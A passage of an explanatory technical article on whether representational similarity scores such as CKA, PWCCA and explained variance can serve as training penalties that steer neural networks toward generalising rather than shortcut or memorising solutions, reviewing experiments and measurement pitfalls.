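# Using the similarity of learned representations to steer neural networks toward solutions that generalise

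## Why networks that fit the same data can fail differently

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one as a classifier, an engineer feeds it labelled examples and computes a *training loss*, a number that is high when the network's answers are wrong or unsure and low when they are confidently right. An optimisation procedure, usually some version of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), then makes small changes to the weights to lower the loss. Modern networks have so many weights that many different settings bring the loss close to zero. Networks with these different settings all fit the training data, but they can behave quite differently on new inputs.

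A *regulariser*, or penalty, is an extra term in the loss that favours some of these solutions over others:

total loss = training loss + λ × penalty

The number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The most familiar regulariser, weight decay, penalises large weights. A less familiar kind acts on the network's *representations*. If a thousand photographs are fed through a network and the output of every unit in one layer is recorded for each photograph, the resulting table of numbers is that layer's representation of those photographs. Researchers have scores for how similar two such tables are, and most scores that a computer can calculate can also be used in a loss. They hope that a penalty based on such a score will steer training toward networks that keep working when the data change.

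The *seed* is the random number that sets a network's initial weights and the order of its training data. An *ensemble* combines the predictions or features of several trained networks; if the networks differ only by seed, it is a *random ensemble*. New data are *in distribution* if they come from the same source as the training data, in the same proportions, and *out of distribution* (OOD) otherwise.

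### Four pictures

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives a thought experiment about classifying photographs of cows and camels. Suppose either animal can appear on a green or a beige background, but the training set contains only cows on green and camels on beige. One network learns to identify the animal, while another learns to label green backgrounds as cows and beige ones as camels.

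| Picture | In training? | Animal-reading network | Background-reading network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | yes | cow | cow |
| Camel on sand | yes | camel | camel |
| Cow on sand | no | cow | camel |
| Camel on grass | no | camel | cow |

Both networks score 100% on the training data and on new photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, so testing on held-out data of the same kind doesn't distinguish them. On photographs of cows on sand and camels on grass, which were missing from training, the network that relies on the animal still scores 100%, while the one that relies on the background scores zero, which is worse than guessing.

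A third network might store each training photograph with its label. It also scores 100% in training, but it can only guess when shown a new photograph of a cow on grass. This is a *memorising solution*. The network that uses the background is a *shortcut solution*, because it relies on a feature that predicts the label in training but not once the data change. The network that uses the animal itself is a *generalising solution*.

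*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) defines the *spurious ratio* of a dataset as the share of inputs on which the shortcut gives the correct label. The ratio is 1 for the cow and camel training set, 0.5 for a test set with all four kinds of picture in equal numbers, and 0 for a test set with only the two kinds missing from the training set.

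Something like this happens with real cows. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, show a commercial image recogniser labelling a cow in a pasture with 99% confidence and missing cows on a beach. They then measured the effect on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. A classifier that made 19.06% errors at camera locations it had seen in training made 41.04% errors at new locations in the same region, with the same species. (Cropping each photograph to the animal brought both figures down, to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error still more than doubled. So scenery is probably not the whole story.)

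### Equal scores, unequal networks

Memorising is the easier failure to catch, because testing on held-out data reveals it. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an Inception image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, then trained it again with every label replaced by a random one. Training accuracy was 100% both times, so it could not distinguish the two networks. On held-out photographs with true labels, the first network scored 85.75% and the second 9.78%, about what guessing would get with ten classes.

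In the same experiments, adding a weight decay penalty raised Inception's test accuracy on the true labels only from 85.75% to 86.03%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisers may help but are neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation.

A network that relies on a shortcut can still do well on held-out data from the same distribution as its training data. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe the possible rules as nested sets. Some rules fit the training data, fewer also work on new data from the same distribution, and fewer still work on data from a different one. In their toy example, a network had to tell stars from moons. The training images always had stars in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners, and a plain network learned to classify them by location. Shape, location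 and the number of white pixels all separated the two classes, so only a test set that broke the link between these features could show which one the network had used. Geirhos and colleagues also concede that which rule counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder". Recognising cows by the grass around them would be fine if cows really did live only on grass.

Networks trained on the same data can generalise very differently. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took BERT, an early language model, and trained it further 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random seed. On examples like the training data, the 100 networks all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But their scores ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% on sentence pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and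 "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first doesn't imply the second. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the networks that failed used a strategy close to treating each sentence as an unordered bag of words, while the better ones used syntax.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) shows an even cleaner split between networks that classify strings of parentheses. A network can check that the parentheses nest properly, or only count whether there are as many opening as closing ones. The string ")(" has equal numbers of each but is not properly nested. On a test set of such strings, a network that has learned nesting scores 100% and one that has learned counting scores 0%.

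Image networks show a milder version of this. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, with different seeds. Mean accuracy on ordinary test photographs was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A larger network with much more pretraining reached 55.5% on the pixelated images, but its accuracy on them still varied about eight times as much across seeds as it did on the ordinary photographs.

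D'Amour and colleagues call this situation *underspecification*: the training procedure could return many networks with equally good in-distribution scores, and nothing in it favours those that will also do well on other distributions. They distinguish it from a structural conflict, where the shortcut contains real extra information about the training labels. Their example is the surgical ink that doctors draw around skin lesions they already suspect. A network that ignores the ink loses some in-distribution accuracy. The distinction matters for regularisers because, in an underspecified problem, a penalty only has to select among equally good networks, which in principle doesn't reduce in-distribution accuracy. In a structural conflict, the penalty opposes the training loss, and its weight λ determines which has more influence.

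### MNIST-CIFAR and simplicity bias

Sometimes networks trained from different random seeds all learn the same solution, and it generalises poorly. Training a hundred networks and looking for a good one can help only when some seeds lead to better solutions.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built a dataset that shows this clearly. Each image in MNIST-CIFAR places a handwritten digit (from MNIST) above a small photograph (from CIFAR-10). In one class, the digit is always a zero and the photograph is always a car; in the other, they are always a one and a truck. There are 50,000 training images, and either half of an image is enough to get its label right.

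Shah and colleagues tested which half of the image each network used by replacing either the digit or the photograph in every test image with one from another randomly chosen image. Replacing the photographs left the class scores of all four standard architectures essentially unchanged, while replacing the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. The networks ignored the photographs when a digit was available, even though the photographs were not too hard to learn. One of the four architectures reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

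This is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of training to make a network rely on only the easiest predictive feature. For a set of artificial datasets, Shah and colleagues define a feature as simpler if a boundary with fewer straight pieces can separate the classes using it. A feature with all the positives on one side and all the negatives on the other needs one piece, while a feature whose positives and negatives alternate in five bands needs four. They proved that, in a small network with one hidden layer, SGD puts nearly all its useful weight on the one-piece feature, roughly √d times as much as on a three-band alternative, where d is the number of input coordinates.

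In their experiments, the networks used only the simple feature even when it was less reliable. With added noise, the one-cut feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while each of the seven-band features gave 100%. The networks got about 95%.

The usual intuition is that training stops at the first feature because examples the network already gets right produce almost no gradient (Yunis, 2026, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*). In the standard classification loss, an example to which the network gives probability p of the correct label contributes −log p, and the gradient with respect to that label's score is proportional in size to 1 − p. Once the network has used the digit to raise p to 0.99, this gradient is a hundredth of its maximum, so there is very little left to make the network learn to use the truck.

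Yunis also ran a harsher version of the MNIST-CIFAR test, swapping the two classes of digit while keeping the labels fixed. Error rose to nearly 100%, whereas swapping the photographs had no effect. Networks trained with Muon, a recent optimiser that spreads learning more evenly across features, also ignored the photographs. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports more mixed results on a different task, classifying handwritten digits with an added pixel that gives away the label. Muon learned both features at once, which helped when the pixel was bright but hurt when it was faint, because SGD then favoured the digit.

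*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes simplicity bias as generally good for generalisation, with the best amount depending on the task. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains when it should give way to a more complex rule. The paper treats learning as compression, where the aim is to minimise the length of the rule plus the length of whatever the rule leaves unexplained about the labels. A longer rule reduces that total only when the simple rule gets enough of the data wrong. In the cow example, the background rule has no exceptions in training, so a million more cows on grass would never favour the longer animal rule, but a modest number of cows on sand would.

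MNIST-CIFAR is an extreme case because its two features sit in separate halves of the image and its shortcut predicts the label perfectly. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers keep using such partly artificial datasets because nobody has a general, rigorous definition of a "feature", and in these datasets everyone can agree on what the features are.

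### Two opposite proposals

One way to use representations is to train networks to have similar ones. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) found that networks trained on true labels resembled one another more than networks trained on random labels did, and suggested in closing that this might be turned into a regulariser. A plausible rationale is that true labels constrain what a network can do, while random labels can be memorised in many arbitrary ways. The simplest version adds a *matching penalty* of 1 − s, where s is a score between 0 and 1 for how similar the network's representations are to those of a reference network.

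For this to work, similarity between representations has to help produce generalisation, not merely accompany it. The reference network also has to be a good one, and the cow example shows why that is hard to ensure. The proposal is motivated by the contrast between generalising and memorising, but an ordinary held-out test already catches memorising. Networks that rely on the background may resemble one another just as closely as networks that rely on the animal. If a new network is trained to match a reference that relies on the background, the penalty will, if anything, reinforce the shortcut. A reference trained on all four kinds of picture would be safe, but anyone who had one would already have the network they wanted.

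There is also an objection in principle to removing the internal differences between equally accurate networks. Heljakka, Trapp and colleagues (2022), in *Representational Multiplicity Should Be Exposed, Not Eliminated*, argue that these differences show what the data leave undetermined, and that training them away would make people overestimate how well the model generalises.

The opposite proposal is to make networks learn different representations. If every seed leads to the same shortcut, such as relying on the background, then a random ensemble will rely on it too. Shah and colleagues found that ensembles of independently trained networks still relied only on the simplest feature. One can instead train one network normally, then train a second with a *diversity penalty*, which grows as its representations come to resemble the first network's. In the simplest case, the penalty is s itself.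 Relying on the grass, as the first network does, now incurs a penalty, so relying on the cow may become the easier way to fit the labels. Yunis, who knows of no generic cure for simplicity bias, pursues a version of this approach.

Steering a network away from another network's representations relies on the assumptions that the useful feature can be learned from the same training data and that networks with different internal representations use different features. The second assumption is stronger than it seems, because a network can differ from one that relies on grass either by relying on the sky or by relying on grass but encoding it differently.

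Benoit and colleagues first find several diverse networks, then choose one using extra information, such as a few labelled examples from the new distribution or a person's judgement. If the first stage works perfectly, it might yield one network that relies on the animal and another that relies on the background. Given a picture of a cow standing on sand, the first would predict cow and the second camel. If they are equally confident, averaging their predictions gives a tie on the kind of picture where help was needed. A single labelled photograph of a cow on a beach would be enough to show which network to choose.

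## Measuring how similar two networks' representations are

Comparing two networks' representations means comparing two tables of activations, one from a layer of each network. The first network's table, X, has a row for each of n inputs and a column for each of the layer's p₁ units (neurons). The second network's table, Y, has rows for the same inputs in the same order, and p₂ columns. The obvious approach is to compare the columns by position, the first column of X with the first column of Y, and so on.

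Comparing two networks' activations unit by unit fails because the numbering of units is arbitrary. If an engineer swaps units 3 and 7 of a trained network, along with all the weights attached to them, the network computes the same function, but two columns of its table of activations trade places. Networks trained from different seeds differ by at least this kind of shuffle, and usually by more, because a feature carried by one unit in the first network may be spread across several units in the second. Morcos and colleagues point out that one-to-one matches between units are hard to find even when two networks have learned the same task.

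### Which differences should not count

A score therefore must not depend on the order of the columns, but researchers disagree about which other transformations should leave it unchanged. A *rotation* mixes the columns but preserves all distances and angles between inputs (shuffling the columns is a special case). *Uniform scaling* multiplies the whole table by one number. An *invertible linear map* is any reversible mixing of the columns, and may stretch some directions and squash others.

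There is a good argument for ignoring all invertible linear maps. The next layer multiplies X by a weight matrix W. If X becomes XA and W becomes A⁻¹W, the product is the same, so the network's output doesn't change.

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) give two reasons why a similarity score shouldn't disregard all invertible linear maps. First, they prove that such a score can fail to distinguish between layers. Consider a layer's table of activations, with one row per input. If the layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, and no row is a linear combination of the others, then some invertible linear map turns the table into any other table of the same size whose rows are also independent. The score must therefore give all these tables the same value. A layer with 512 units tested on 256 photographs has enough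 units for this to happen. Second, stretching activations more in some directions than others affects training. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which activations vary most, and networks trained from different seeds tend to agree on those directions. A score that disregards such stretching can't distinguish a pair of networks that agree only on the directions of greatest variation from a pair that agree only on the directions of least variation. Kornblith and colleagues conclude that a score should disregard only rotation and uniform scaling.

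### Three scores

All three scores below start by *centring* the tables, which means subtracting each column's mean from its entries. In the formulas, X' is X with rows and columns exchanged, and ||M|| is the Frobenius norm of M, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) looks for combinations of units that behave alike in the two networks. Morcos and colleagues use a version called projection-weighted CCA, or PWCCA:

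1. Find the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly across the inputs. Call the correlation ρ₁ and the sum on X's side h₁.
2. Find the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continue until the narrower layer has no directions left.
3. Rescale each hᵢ to length 1 and measure how much of X it accounts for: αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|, where xⱼ is the j-th column of X. Divide the α's by their total so that they sum to 1.
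4. The score is Σ αᵢρᵢ.

Earlier work took a plain average of the correlations. Morcos and colleagues found that many of the correlations kept changing long after a network's performance had settled, which suggested that part of the representation was noise. On synthetic tables with a known amount of shared structure, the plain average fell as they added noise, while the weighted average fell much less. The weights come from X alone, so swapping the two networks can change the score.

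*Explained variance* is more direct. It is the share of the variation in X that the best linear prediction from Y can reproduce:

R² = 1 − min over B of ||X − YB||² / ||X||²

This score is also asymmetric. Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring new ways*, adapted it to train a new network to differ from an old one. They train a small linear layer to predict the new network's activations from the old network's, rather than solving for the best B exactly, while the new network's loss penalises it for being predictable. The same layer is used for the whole dataset, so it can't fit each batch separately.

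*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) avoids matching units at all. For each network, take the dot product between the representations of every pair of inputs. This gives two n × n tables, XX' and YY', recording which inputs each network treats as alike. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between these two tables, and some algebra turns it into a formula that doesn't require building them:

CKA(X, Y) = ||X'Y||² / (||X'X|| ||Y'Y||)

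CKA runs from 0 to 1, is symmetric, and doesn't change if either table is rotated or uniformly scaled. It can change if a table is stretched more in some directions than others, because each direction counts in proportion to the variance along it. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) found that very wide or deep networks can have long runs of layers in which a single direction explains most of the variance. CKA between two such layers measures little more than whether their dominant directions line up.

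Kornblith and colleagues proposed a sanity check for similarity measures. If two copies of a network are trained from different seeds, the fifth layer of one should be most similar to the fifth layer of the other. Across ten small image networks, linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, explained variance 45.4%, and PWCCA 11.1%, which is about what picking layers at random would give. On Transformers, all the measures did reasonably well. CKA's performance on this test is a large part of why it became the default. But the test only checks whether a measure can match layers by depth, and a regulariser needs a measure that can detect which feature a network uses to classify.

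### The four pictures again

The cow and camel example is small enough to work out by hand. The four pictures, in order, are cow on grass, cow on sand, camel on grass and camel on sand. A network that responds only to the animal has the single column s = (1, 1, −1, −1), and one that responds only to the background has b = (1, −1, 1, −1). Both columns already have mean zero.

On all four pictures, the dot product of s and b is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, so CKA is 0. The training set contains only the first and last pictures, where s and b are both (1, −1), so the dot product is 2 and CKA is 2² / (2 × 2) = 1. The same two networks therefore score as completely different or identical, depending on which pictures are used to calculate CKA.

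A third network might represent both features, with columns s and b. Comparing it with the animal network on all four pictures gives X'Y = (4, 0), ||X'X|| = 4 and ||Y'Y|| = 4√2, so CKA is 16 / (16√2), or about 0.71. The table adds the other two scores and includes versions of this network in which one feature is three times as strong as the other. Explained variance here is the share of the other network's variation that the animal network can predict.

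| Compared with the animal network | PWCCA, four pictures | Explained variance, four pictures | CKA, four pictures | CKA, training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both, equally strong | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Both, animal stronger | 1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Both, background stronger | 1 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 1 |

The last three networks contain the same information, and a suitable final layer could identify the animal perfectly from any of them. PWCCA is 1 for all three, but CKA ranges from 0.11 to 0.99 depending on how strongly each feature is expressed. This suggests how a network could lower its CKA without changing its predictions.

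The last column matters more for regularisers. On the training pictures, no score can distinguish a network that relies on the animal from one that relies on the background, because the two features have the same value in every picture. Real layers represent many more than two features, so two real networks would score below 1, but only because of those other features.

A few counterexamples in the data don't lower the CKA much. If the two classes are equally common and have the same spurious ratio r, the CKA between s and b is (2r − 1)². It is still 0.96 when 1% of pictures break the pattern, and 0.81 when 5% do. It reaches 0 at r = 0.5 and climbs back to 1 at r = 0, where the two networks give opposite answers on every picture. This is because CKA compares how networks group their inputs, and swapping the names of the groups doesn't change the grouping.

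The choice of inputs determines which differences between the networks can affect the score. None of the three formulas uses labels, so one could compute a penalty on unlabelled photographs of cows on beaches, if they are available.

### Small batches

Training runs on *minibatches*, small samples of the data, and a penalty needs a gradient on each one. Linear CKA is made of matrix products, sums and square roots, so its gradient is easy to compute. In *Training the Untrainable*, Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues (2024) use 1 − CKA on each minibatch as a matching penalty. They note that any differentiable similarity function could replace it if it is fast enough to compute at every step. Wald and colleagues used explained variance, a correlation score and linear CKA in the same way. CCA is differentiable in principle, but it requires inverting each layer's covariance matrix, which is unstable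 when some directions have little variance and impossible when the batch has fewer inputs than the layer has units. Scores that count shared nearest neighbours change in jumps, so they give no useful gradient.

CKA has its own trouble with small batches. The diagonal of XX' holds each input's dot product with itself, which is always positive and, in a wide layer, much larger than the other entries. Any two networks agree that each picture resembles itself, so the score comes out high even if they agree on nothing else. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation for tables of random numbers. When both have p columns, it simplifies to

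CKA of unrelated tables ≈ p / (p + n + 1)

For a layer of 512 units, that is 0.94 with a batch of 32 inputs, 0.80 with 128, and 0.05 with 10,000. Murphy and colleagues also compared image networks with human brain recordings, then shuffled which recording went with which image. Ordinary CKA barely dropped for one kind of recording and didn't drop at all for the other.

The usual correction sets the diagonals to zero and adjusts for what is left. Write K and L for XX' and YY' with zeros on their diagonals, and 1 for a column of ones. The corrected measure of agreement is

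H(K, L) = [ tr(KL) + (1'K1)(1'L1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1'KL1) / (n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3))

and the corrected CKA is H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) H(L, L)), which can dip slightly below zero. Nguyen and colleagues average each of the three H terms over many minibatches before dividing, and prove that the result converges to the value for the whole dataset. In practice the batch size then hardly matters: *Objectives Matter* (2023) reports no noticeable differences between batches of 32 and batches of 1,024. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) ran the scrambling check on corrected CKA with 25,000 inputs and got at most 0.00054.

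However, a training step uses one batch rather than an average over many, so even the corrected score is noisy there. The correction is also not always used. Subramaniam and colleagues print the uncorrected formula, and Murphy and colleagues observe that earlier papers using CKA to make networks more brain-like don't mention correcting it. A constant offset would be harmless in a loss because it has no gradient, but the offset in uncorrected CKA depends on how many directions a representation spreads its variance over, which training can change. In principle, a network could therefore improve an uncorrected penalty by spreading or concentrating its activations, without changing which inputs it treats as alike.

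In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) correct inflated similarity scores with a method that works for any score. They scramble the rows of Y and recompute the score a few hundred times, then treat the value that only 5% of the scrambled scores exceed as the new zero. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which inflates scores further because more layers give more chances of a high score by luck. The paper corrects for this too.

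Earlier work had famously found that vision and language models become more alike as they become more capable. Across 204 pairs of models, calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for a score based on shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. So raw CKA values from networks of different widths and depths aren't safely comparable.

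### How far the scores can be trusted

Nobody has a ground truth for how similar two representations are, so the best way to test a similarity score is to build networks that should differ in a known way and check whether the score detects the difference. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) did this for 24 scores with six tests, on 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (sets of linked items, such as papers that cite each other).

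Two of the tests are directly relevant to regularisers. In the label randomisation test, some groups of networks train on true labels and others on partly or wholly random ones. In the shortcut test, the training inputs contain an artificial feature that, depending on the group, reveals the label always, sometimes or no more often than chance. A good score should rate networks from the same group as more alike than networks from different groups. The table gives results for one architecture and dataset of each type, where 1 means perfect separation. Jaccard similarity, included for comparison, measures how much two networks agree on each input's nearest neighbours.

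| Score | Random labels: images | text | graphs | Shortcuts: images | text | graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Explained variance | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| PWCCA | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Jaccard | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.83 |

The image results are encouraging for penalising shortcuts, but Klabunde and colleagues computed the similarities on test images where the artificial feature was random, which corresponds to using all four cow and camel pictures. The results show that CKA can separate shortcut networks from others on inputs where the shortcut doesn't predict the label. A penalty computed on ordinary training batches doesn't have that advantage.

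The text results are much worse. CKA scored only 0.38 on shortcuts in this example, even though it ranked first overall on text across all the tests. It ranked eighth on images and eleventh on graphs, and no similarity score did well everywhere. Another test checked whether networks that differ only by seed have less similar representations when their accuracies are further apart. For CKA the correlations were 0.36 on images, 0.27 on graphs and −0.06 on text, so a high CKA score between two networks is weak evidence that they are equally accurate.

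One reason to be cautious about high CKA scores is that CKA mixes two kinds of similarity. Two networks may both group dogs with dogs and cars with cars, and they may also represent the relationships among individual dogs in similar ways. According to a 2026 workshop paper, *Dogs aren't Cars*, the first kind dominates whenever the inputs span many categories, so CKA mostly reflects that both networks can do the task. The vision models that were most similar by CKA had the lowest capacity, and the paper attributes their similarity to being unable to represent more than the categories. Comparing the models on dog breeds alone removed the shared category structure and exposed differences between architectures. This is compatible with a 2019 finding by Kornblith and colleagues that, in the last hidden layer of networks trained on ten classes, the part of the representation that two networks shared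 had about ten dimensions.

This is a problem for both proposals. On varied images, a matching penalty may mostly reward a network for classifying them correctly, which the training loss already does, and a diversity penalty partly penalises it for the same thing.

Low similarity scores can mislead too. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) start from four units that respond to directions around a circle, each covering half of it. Turning all four preferred directions by the same angle gives an equally good representation, since no direction on a circle is special, but it changes the dot products between the representations of different inputs. With four test inputs spaced 90 degrees apart around the circle, no two representations overlap at one setting of the angle, while at another each overlaps with its neighbours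 by one half. The CKA between these two equally good representations is 0.82.

The effect also appears in trained networks. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small networks to compress and reconstruct rotated copies of one handwritten character. Two networks had a lower CKA the further apart their preferred angles were (a correlation of −0.91), but a network's preferred angle had no clear relation to how well it reconstructed the images. The effect shrinks when many units cover the circle, although training sometimes left only four effectively in use. Photographs of cows lack this perfect symmetry, so it is unclear how much of this carries over to ordinary classifiers. Still, the result shows that a low CKA doesn't necessarily mean two networks have learned different features.

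Scores also vary from one natural dataset to another. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) compared every pair of 64 vision models on 23 datasets using linear CKA. Scores shifted most for pairs with middling similarity. The relative order of the pairs was more stable. If one pair was more alike than another on one dataset, it usually was on a second dataset too, with an average correlation of 0.756 (standard deviation 0.124). The training objective affected this consistency more than architecture or model size did. Models trained without labels were the most consistent, and models trained to classify, the kind most similarity penalties target, were the least.

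### Choosing a measure, layer, inputs and batch size

For a similarity penalty, the choice of measure is mostly between linear CKA and explained variance. Suppose an old network represents the animal and the background equally, and a new one represents only the background. The CKA between them is 0.71, so the new network counts as partly different just because it dropped a feature. Explained variance is 1, because everything in the new network's representation can be predicted from the old one's, so the new network doesn't count as different at all. Explained variance therefore seems the better fit if the aim is to find features that the old network lacks.

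The choice of layer matters because the last layers have to separate the classes, which limits how different two accurate networks can be there. Wald and colleagues could make the middle layers of a 34-layer image network almost completely dissimilar to those of the network trained before it, but early and late layers stayed more alike. Layers near the targeted one also became less similar, though this effect faded after the next point where the network reduces its image resolution. Subramaniam and colleagues matched the reference network's layers to layers spaced evenly through the new network, so each layer of an 18-layer reference was matched to every second or third layer of a 50-layer network. They found that matching more layers worked better.

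Training batches are convenient inputs because their activations have to be computed anyway. Checking for a particular shortcut requires some inputs on which the shortcut fails. If shared category structure is a concern, the comparison can be limited to inputs within a single class. For measuring similarity after training, Ciernik and colleagues found that a varied sample of 10,000 images was enough to estimate linear CKA accurately on ImageNet, which has over a million images.

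Whether a batch is large enough depends on the number of columns, which researchers can partly choose in image networks. A layer with 64 filters on a 32 × 32 grid has 65,536 columns if each position counts separately, but only 64 if the activations are averaged over positions, as Morcos and colleagues did. At a batch size of 128, the approximation for unrelated tables gives an uncorrected CKA of 0.998 with 65,536 columns and 0.33 with 64. Scrambling the rows of one table and recomputing the score gives the corresponding baseline for a real pair of networks.

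## Checking whether similarity goes with generalisation

A matching penalty makes sense only if similarity helps to produce generalisation. So it matters how strong a link Morcos and colleagues found between the two, and what else could explain it.

### True labels and random labels

Morcos and colleagues trained two groups of five image networks on CIFAR-10. All ten had the same architecture but different initial weights. One group learned the true labels, while the other learned randomly shuffled ones. The shuffled labels were the same for all five networks in that group, so they were memorising identical answers. Every network reached a training loss near zero.

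They then compared the networks in pairs, layer by layer, using the CCA distance, which is one minus the weighted CCA score. Each pair contained two true-label networks, two random-label networks, or one of each.

In the early layers, all three kinds of pair were about equally similar. This makes sense if early layers mostly detect edges and other simple patterns, which are useful whatever the labels are. In the later hidden layers, pairs of true-label networks were much more similar than the other pairs. Two random-label networks were only as similar to each other as to a true-label network, even though they had memorised the same answers.

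The outputs, which are class probabilities, were nearly identical within each group on training images because every network had fitted its labels. On test images, only the true-label networks had similar outputs. A similarity score computed on training images therefore can't detect memorisation from the outputs, though it can from later hidden layers.

The result depends on the similarity measure. Cosine and Euclidean distance, which compare activations unit by unit, showed no difference between the groups. The networks that generalised also differed from each other, with CCA distances well above zero in later layers. The experiment compares only two extremes, entirely true and entirely random labels, on one dataset. In later tests by Klabunde and colleagues, CKA separated such groups perfectly on images but much less well on text and graphs.

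### The correlation of −0.96

A second experiment by Morcos and colleagues seems to show that similarity predicts how well networks generalise even when they all learn true labels. They trained groups of five networks at each of 13 widths, from a quarter to seven times the standard number of filters per layer. The average CCA distance within a group fell from about 0.47 for the narrowest networks to about 0.28 for the widest, while test accuracy rose. The correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.96. Since the distances came from training images, Morcos and colleagues suggested that one might predict test accuracy without a validation set.

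To check that this wasn't an artefact of comparing layers of different sizes, they always compared 128 randomly chosen filters from the last layer, however wide it was. The distance between untrained networks fell only from about 0.67 to 0.63 as width increased, so most of the effect comes from training.

But width could still be affecting both accuracy and similarity. Wider networks were more accurate in this experiment, and we would expect them to be more similar for a separate reason. In theory, the units of a very wide network behave like random draws from a common distribution. With enough draws, the units in one network can reproduce almost any pattern found in the other, and the CCA distance approaches zero. If width raises accuracy and similarity for different reasons, the two will be strongly correlated even if neither affects the other. The experiment also has only 13 widths, so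 the correlation rests on far fewer independent comparisons than the number of networks suggests.

To separate these explanations, one would hold width fixed and check whether more similar networks are still more accurate. The available evidence that they are is much weaker than the −0.96 result. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of identical size with different seeds and learning rates. The networks fell into five clusters, largely according to learning rate, but many networks in different clusters had similar test accuracy. In Klabunde and colleagues' tests of networks that differed only by seed, CKA similarity was only weakly related to how close the networks were in accuracy.

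### Agreement on unseen images

One can also compare networks' predictions rather than their internal activations. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks from different initial weights in each of three conditions: CIFAR-10 with true labels, the same images with fixed random labels, and images made of random pixels.

They measured disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For M networks that assign probabilities p₁, …, p_M to the classes, with average p̄, this is

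JSD = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose one network is certain that a picture shows a cow and another is certain that it shows a camel. Their average is 50–50, which has an entropy of one bit, while each network's own entropy is zero, so the JSD is one bit. If both networks had said 50–50, the JSD would be zero. The measure therefore distinguishes networks that confidently contradict each other from networks that are unsure in the same way.

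With true labels, disagreement stayed low on both training and test images. With random labels, the networks diverged for a while during training, then agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On test images, their confidence and disagreement both kept growing. The contrast was even stronger with random pixels.

Attri and Guth found that when they varied the initial weights of memorising networks, the predictions for a test image were spread evenly over the ten classes, even though the networks fit the same training set perfectly. This rules out the possibility that memorising networks all give each new image the label of the most similar training image, using roughly the same notion of similarity, because they would then agree on new images. It also means that a network's confidence does not indicate whether it has memorised.

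Networks trained on true labels not only make similar final predictions but also learn to classify images in a similar order. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet and recorded, after each pass through the data, what share of the copies classified each image correctly. Nearly all the networks were right on some images and nearly all were wrong on others. If they had learned independently and were right half the time, about half of them would have been right on a typical image. As training continued, the networks learned to classify more images correctly, in much the same order.

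Networks with different architectures also learned the images in a similar order. Hacohen and colleagues scored each image by how early networks learned it. The scores from ResNet-50 and from AlexNet, an older and much less accurate network, had a correlation of 0.87. Networks trained on random labels no longer shared a common order.

These results fit the idea that agreement accompanies generalisation, but two of their other results weaken the link. On some artificial datasets, such as striped patches that differ in angle and colour, networks learned the task successfully but learned the examples in different orders, so a common order is not necessary for generalisation. On ImageNet, networks that misclassified an image tended to give it the same wrong label, so agreement can be high even on images that every network gets wrong.

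### Disagreement as an estimate of test error

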